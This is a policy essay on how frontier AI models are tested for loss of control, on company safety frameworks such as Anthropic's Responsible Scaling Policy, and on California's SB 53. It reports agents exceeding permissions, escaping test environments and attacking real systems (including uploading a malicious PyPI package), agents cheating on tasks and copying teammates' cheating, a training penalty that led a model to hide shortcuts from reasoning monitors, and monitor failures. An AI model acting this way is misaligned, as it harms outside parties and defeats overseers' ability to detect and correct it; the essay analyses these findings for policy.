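A test for loss of control has to predict what a model will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Testers build situations in which a model could cheat, exceed its permissions or resist oversight, and count how often it does. Developers now routinely include these tests in their assessments. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) called the company's approach to the risk of misaligned models exploratory. A year later, the company's report on Gemini 4 Argon had a long section on loss of control.

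In the summer of 2026, several models attacked real computer systems during cyber tests, which gave researchers an unusual chance to compare test results with real behaviour. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

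Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were also involved in the institute's tests.

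In September Anthropic published a detailed assessment of its own incidents, four by then. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

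In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September after several experiments. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

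Another experiment replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, yet it went beyond its permitted environment about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions.

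These experiments show progress, because researchers can now change one detail of a situation and measure the effect on a model's behaviour. However, they took place after the harm, and Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

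The evidence on mitigations is mixed. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems it could access stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The filters on the public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents that Anthropic studied closely. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have caught two but missed the most serious one, which involved Mythos 5. Three incidents are too few to give a reliable success rate, and Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards. It has since given METR, an independent testing organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

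Monitoring may also become harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report tests indicating that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. UK AISI warns in *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

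### When a model recognises a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it detects a test, so the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

The Anthropic incidents show that a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote that a real situation was a simulation and did things that would have been harmless only in one. A model that misbehaves in an obvious exercise might therefore act properly elsewhere, or it might treat real work as an exercise, and testers would need to know which.

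More realistic tests help, but they still cannot fully show how a model would act outside a test. In Anthropic's recreation of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure therefore does not establish what they would do on the real internet, and Anthropic itself is cautious about it. Letting a model attack real companies to find out would be unethical.

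Asking a model about its intentions doesn't give a conclusive answer either. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. If a law required such questioning, the answers would depend partly on who seemed to be reading them.

### Measuring how often models cheat

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The model's score is its average cheating rate over the 25 scenarios.

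Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), an earlier study, gives some support for this ranking. It used different tasks and found the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. Since two teams with different tests got broadly similar results, the tests are probably measuring real differences between models, even though the model versions were not the same.

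The scores are still imprecise and may not predict much outside the test. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval (the range of true rates compatible with the data) runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A bigger difficulty is that agents increasingly work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated as well. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a law required agents to cheat rarely when tested alone, companies could comply and still sell systems that cheat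 often when several agents share their work.

### Google's training penalty

Developers could also lower a measured rate without improving the behaviour. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any product, in which it accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

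Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was one small run and one comparison, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But a decline is what one would expect when training penalises mentions of shortcuts.

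*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode is also a good argument against a law that judges models by how rarely their reasoning mentions misconduct, because companies would have a reason to train the mentions away, and monitors that read the reasoning would then detect less misconduct. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues more generally that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

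### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now help build their successors. If this greatly speeds up development, companies and governments will have less time to find and fix each new model's problems. Testers can give a model research tasks and score the results. But a model that does well on individual tasks may not speed up a whole laboratory, because people still have to choose the experiments, check the results and wait for computers.

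Developers therefore also study their own operations. In its October report, Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. So the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

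Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may be compatible, since they were made seven weeks apart and he may have meant something looser than the report did. Outsiders can't easily check, because the company holds the evidence and there is no agreed definition of a speed-up.

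Mitigation is also least developed for AI research done by models. A developer can use filters to block strangers' requests for help making a weapon, but it wants its model to do AI research. The remaining options are to monitor the model's work and to limit the pace of AI development. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify, partly to give safety research time to catch up, but nobody has yet measured how well such a limit would work.

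### Can a benchmark certify AI as a crash test certifies a car?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no benchmark can certify a modern AI system as safe. In its account, a crash test works because physics lets engineers predict other crashes from the test. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers when it hits a barrier at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, where the forces are smaller. Drug trials similarly rely on biological theory to decide which patients can represent future ones.

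Modern AI has no comparable theory. A model learns billions of numerical weights from data, and nobody can say in advance which patterns it will rely on. In the paper's example, a regulator tests a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing requests with that word and still give a child dangerous instructions when the word is missing. A longer list would not solve this, because the regulator would still not know what the toy had learned.

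This is a strong argument against treating a test score as a guarantee, but it sets too high a standard for regulation in general. A randomised trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how, if the patients in the trial resemble those who will take it. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs have side effects for unknown reasons, and say that regulation needs only the best causal theory available at the time. A developer could get a useful estimate of how often a model makes everyday errors by testing it on a fair sample of ordinary requests. The estimate is much less useful for catastrophic risk, because attackers look for untested requests and agents run into situations that nobody planned, such as Anthropic's misconfigured exercise.

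Crash tests also show less than the comparison suggests. A frontal test reveals little about a side collision, so regulators need a separate test for that. AI testers can add cases in the same way, as Anthropic did after its incidents. But a general-purpose model can do far more kinds of tasks than there are ways for a car to crash, so many more tests are missing.

A test can also be useful without certifying anything. If a toy gives dangerous advice during testing, the regulator can keep it off the market without explaining why it did so. Researchers can also establish some causes by experiment, as Anthropic's replays show, but so far only for particular models in particular situations.

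Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval of AI decisions in high-risk uses and clear warnings about possible failures in other uses. Human approval suits a system that recommends whether to grant bail, but it is less suited to autonomous agents. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the run that led to the PyPI attack, and a person approving each one would have had little time to think about any of them. The proposal would also do little to stop someone from getting help with a weapon from an ordinary chatbot.

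### What a law could require today

A law could already require much of what good testers do. It could not yet set a pass mark that deserves much trust.

| Risk | A law could require today | A law could not yet define |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Realistic tests in networks checked for isolation, with transcripts audited for cheating | A score below which a model is harmless |
| Biological weapons | Expert testing, safeguards where danger cannot be ruled out, and published failure rates | How much help to a novice is too much, and a standard way to measure it |
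| Loss of control | Saved transcripts, monitoring of agents and prompt incident reports | A test result that shows how a model will behave in real use |
| Faster AI research | Regular reports on AI's share of the work, by a stated method | The speed-up at which development should pause |

Saved transcripts deserve more attention than they usually get, because companies need them to correct mistaken accounts of incidents and outside auditors need them to check those accounts. Anthropic missed its fourth incident in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only when gathering more records for METR. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

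The centre's report calls for safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities, whatever the model is used for. This suits general-purpose AI better than separate rules for each use, but it depends on measurements that the report says do not exist yet. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls the need for better measurement tools urgent. Until those tools exist, a bad test result can justify a legal demand for safeguards or closer inspection, but the law should not treat a good result as proof of safety.

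Suppose, for example, that a law banned agents that cheat in more than 5% of runs on a test like Gray Swan's. Claude Opus 5.5 would pass with a measured rate of 4.1%, but its true rate on the test could be as high as 7.8%, so a regulator could not say with confidence whether it was above or below the limit. More runs would narrow the range, but they would not show whether a 5% cheating rate on simulated office work is safe for an agent with access to a power grid.

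## What AI companies did without a legal duty

If tests are too weak to support a fixed pass mark, legislators could wait to write the law until companies have experimented and good practices have emerged. Companies have had this freedom to experiment for several years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary safety framework, provides an unusually full record of how one company used it. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

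### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then commitments not to train or release a model above a certain level of dangerous ability without stricter safeguards. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

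In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that work on safeguards would go faster because staff would treat them as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, and that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade rivals and governments to act too.

The ASL-3 rules on releasing models deal mainly with chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources. To meet them, Anthropic developed better classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and some companies built similar classifiers. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but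 the classifiers exist, and they are fairly good evidence that a company will pay for safety research when it needs the results to launch a product. Supporters of SB 1047 expected a required protocol to work the same way.

Anthropic loosened its testing rules in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The first version, from 2023, had set exact numbers, such as a sixfold safety margin and the share of computation (1%) that testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic replaced these with general requirements because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to justify a precise margin. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests. If a legislature had copied the 2023 numbers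 into a statute, companies might still be following them, which supports the argument that strict law is premature.

It is less clear that Anthropic made its later changes because it had learned something. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The argument for this was reasonable, since a would-be poisoner is more likely to trick a public model than to obtain stolen weights. But Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first had to apply the standard. When a company can edit its own rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed a rule because it had learned the rule was wrong or because it was about to break it.

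### What version 3.0 dropped and added

An if-then commitment depends on a test that can show whether its condition has been met, but by early 2026 Anthropic's quick biology tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous. Several developers had faced the same problem in 2025. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

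Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, completely rewrote the previous policy. The old version had committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

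| | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from Anthropic's models | Reduce to an acceptable level, whatever rivals do | Company plans, with separate and stricter recommendations for the industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Set by AI Safety Level | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
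| Published plans and results | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of goals that the company grades itself on |

Besides the ambiguous thresholds, Anthropic blamed governments for moving slowly and caring more about growth and competitiveness. It also said that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models, citing the research organisation RAND's judgement that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation has not yet arisen.

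The promise to delay in version 3.4 covers "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
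- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and a binding promise would matter most. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its executives.

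These commitments also depend on deciding when a model is highly capable. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 has two tests, either of which is enough. The first is whether the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would mean making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

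The same threshold applies to outside review: Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has also been able to ask for one.

Version 3 improves on the old policy in one way. Anthropic must now acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rival models are just as dangerous. If the risk across the industry is high and a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals, the board and the trust must both approve the report, so a careless decision would at least leave a written record.

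Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers made none. He is right about the text, but this means the original promise was weaker than many readers thought. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy requires nothing before a release, so the company "can just release things". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticizes the policy's focus in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She argues that from the beginning it dealt too much with future catastrophes and too little with ordinary errors and misuse.

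### Where the companies' frameworks agree

The other large American developers published broadly similar frameworks. The table describes their 2025 versions, from before California's SB 53 made publication mandatory.

| Framework | Main risks covered | What happens at a danger level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release, and at the highest level during development too |
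| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | A reviewed safety argument before release |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons | No release at the high level, a halt to development at the critical level |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, loss of control | Pass marks on benchmarks |

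All four companies planned to test whether their models could help with biological weapons and cyber attacks, and to tie safeguards to the results. So some common practice emerged without a law. But most of the danger levels are defined with words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and each company decides when its model has reached one.

xAI was the exception because it gave numbers. One condition for releasing a model was that it should lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. Anyone can check whether a model meets this condition, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. A precise rule can therefore be weaker than a vague one.

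The companies also left themselves room to relax their safety commitments depending on what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that year that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic followed in February 2026, when it made its strictest commitments depend on competitors. Companies left to experiment can copy each other's retreats from commitments as well as each other's good safeguards.

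Outside graders still see large differences between AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI leads on risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with more varied outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place overall, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once voluntarily banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

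The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy also omit cyber attack, the danger that its own models demonstrated in 2026. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Anthropic deals with cyber attack in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other rules.

### How much effort goes into safety research

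Estimates of spending on safety research are rough because companies do not usually list it separately in their accounts, and much of the work also improves products. A classifier that blocks weapons advice is clearly a safety measure, but training a model to follow instructions more reliably is partly ordinary product development.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated the full-time safety staff at each organisation in the field, for a total of about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. The count probably misses academics and company staff whose safety work goes by another name, and the field has had more than a year to grow since then. For comparison, Anthropic alone now employs about 5,300 people.

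The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used software to sort a large collection of research papers by subject and found that about 2% of those on AI published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. This is the figure usually cited for safety's share of AI papers, but it is old for such a fast-moving field. It also gives minor and major papers equal weight and excludes research that companies don't publish.

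If each of the 600 technical researchers cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total would be $600 million a year. This estimate is crude, and the true cost per person could easily be half or several times that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments cover several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but spending on safety research would look small even if the estimate were ten times too low.

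In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

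Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have covered a shrinking share of the company's computers, because it promised only 20 per cent of those secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, and the company was growing fast. The announcement also included no schedule and no way for outsiders to check progress. A law could require companies to report their spending on safety research by a fixed definition without any advance in the science of testing, though companies would no doubt argue over the definition.

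### Why a company may do too little

Suppose a new safeguard would cost a company $10 million to develop and would prevent $40 million of expected harm. If the harm would fall mostly on strangers, the company might save only $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Society would gain a net $30 million from the research, but the company would lose $5 million.

If three rivals can copy the safeguard once the company publishes it, society benefits more, but the company that paid for the work gains nothing extra and has given its competitors a safer product. It could keep the method secret, but then the rivals' models would stay dangerous. Testing also puts the company at a disadvantage if it delays a release while a rival goes ahead. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called the contest between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and thought it was bad, according to NPR's *Anthropic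 says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also reward safety, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He sees a similar effect at times with customers and the media. He says the purpose of publishing safety research is for rivals to copy it, because that makes everyone's models safer.

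This is plausible, since companies compete hard for a small number of leading researchers, but his evidence is his own experience, and he does not count the practices that spread this way. The mechanism should work best for practices that job applicants can see and rivals can copy cheaply. Published frameworks fit that description, and they did spread, but costly pauses and years of research with no visible result fit it poorly. Anthropic's own policy has a similar limit. The company promises a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it could do so at comparable or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a release in the meantime.

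Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. So the company has to help cause some of the pressure it wants to counteract.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They write that the company warns of self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support.

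Signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November. People with such different views probably signed for different reasons, so the number is better evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic than of agreement on what a safe company would do.

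The accusation about self-improvement has some support. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing, the company makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Yet in its safety policy, Anthropic treats self-improving AI as a reason for its most demanding precautions.

Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it published the changes with a long explanation, so it is unfair to say it did so "quietly". The complaint about lobbying is more disputed. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic did ask for less enforcement in SB 1047, which the centre's Action Fund had sponsored, but it endorsed SB 53 a year later.

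An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's record to Fortune, repeating the argument for a race to the top and saying that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside testers with access much like an employee's, a step that the White House accord of September 2026 encouraged across the industry.

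The stock market listing will test this defence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation that must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the responsible development of AI, and directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust are to form a majority of its board. But the seven founders each hold shares worth more than $20 billion, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust's control in a dispute over, for example, delaying a model for more tests.

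On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. This goes further than the company's written policy, which promises a delay only in particular competitive situations. If Anthropic broke the spoken promise, critics could embarrass it and staff could resign, as one researcher did in September over safety concerns, but regulators would have no rule to enforce.

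## California's SB 53: a law meant to produce evidence

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety plan. SB 53, which allows this, does not require any particular test or safeguard. It was meant to reveal what companies know about the risks, so that later laws could rest on better evidence. The idea grew out of a debate, after the veto of SB 1047, about how much evidence legislators need before they act.

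### How much evidence a law needs

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers argued that a "highly committal" policy needs strong evidence of the risk it addresses. They asked researchers and policymakers to classify the ways AI could cause harm, measure how much AI adds to each risk, list possible policies, and work out which would suit which circumstances.

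Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that legislators who wait for such evidence may never get it. They found the four tasks too vague for anyone to know when they were complete. They objected mainly that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other developers could not learn from the incident.

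Companies also have a legal reason not to write down what they find. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a dangerous design can sway a jury against the company years later. Unless the law requires every developer to record dangers, the ones that record them most carefully take the greatest legal risk.

Casper and colleagues therefore accept that ignorance can justify postponing limits on what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is also a reason to pass process rules early, because these rules produce the missing knowledge. The paper lists 15 such rules and measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By its count, the United States had only one of the 15 in February 2025, a government AI institute.

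The two groups disagreed less than their tone suggests. Bommasani's group had also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though it did not say what regulators should do about either. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen researchers, including a vice president at Meta, had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

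The weaker part of the reply is Casper and colleagues' claim that a registration rule would impose a negligible burden, since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. If nobody learns anything from that paperwork, the rule also fails to produce evidence. A process rule is worth having only if the reports contain information that could change a decision.

### The California Report

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics for advice on regulating AI. In June 2025, their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group agreed with the bill's critics that the science was immature, including the science of testing models. But it concluded that legislators should therefore accept a wider range of evidence, such as simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, and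 should not wait for harm to occur.

The report uses the early internet to show that first choices about a technology's design and governance can shape it for decades. Like the Collingridge dilemma, this applies to bad early rules too. The cases from consumer products and energy show that regulators did well to draw on the industry's expertise, provided that somebody independent could check its claims.

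Casper and colleagues cite S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped the company play down the danger of smoking. He later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The working group recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would decide how to manage the risks and publish what they did, while outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would let others check those accounts. This approach addresses an omission in Representative Lofgren's case against SB 1047, because she asked for more study without explaining how anyone outside the companies would get the evidence. The report did not endorse any bill, but the Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as an application of its recommendations.

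### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

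| Duty | Who must comply | Timing | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review at least yearly | The public, with redactions |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | By the day of release | The public, with redactions |
| Summarise assessments of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
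| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same office, or another suitable authority in the urgent cases |

A framework has to describe, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, chooses mitigations, uses outside testers and protects its model weights. The law leaves the content of each to the company. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply with a short framework in which it promises one quick test for each danger and leaves the decision to its chief executive.

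The company must then keep its promises, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A large company can therefore no longer relax its framework without saying so, which solves part of the problem that Anthropic's voluntary policy raised. But it can still relax a rule just before breaking it and explain the change a month later. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it wrote for compliance, so it can change some of its promises without changing its legal duties.

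The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The law sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If employees show that a warning contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them without the warning. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

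These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing them. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, so "illusion" goes too far. But SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no rule, and the law is so permissive that many dangers will fall into this category.

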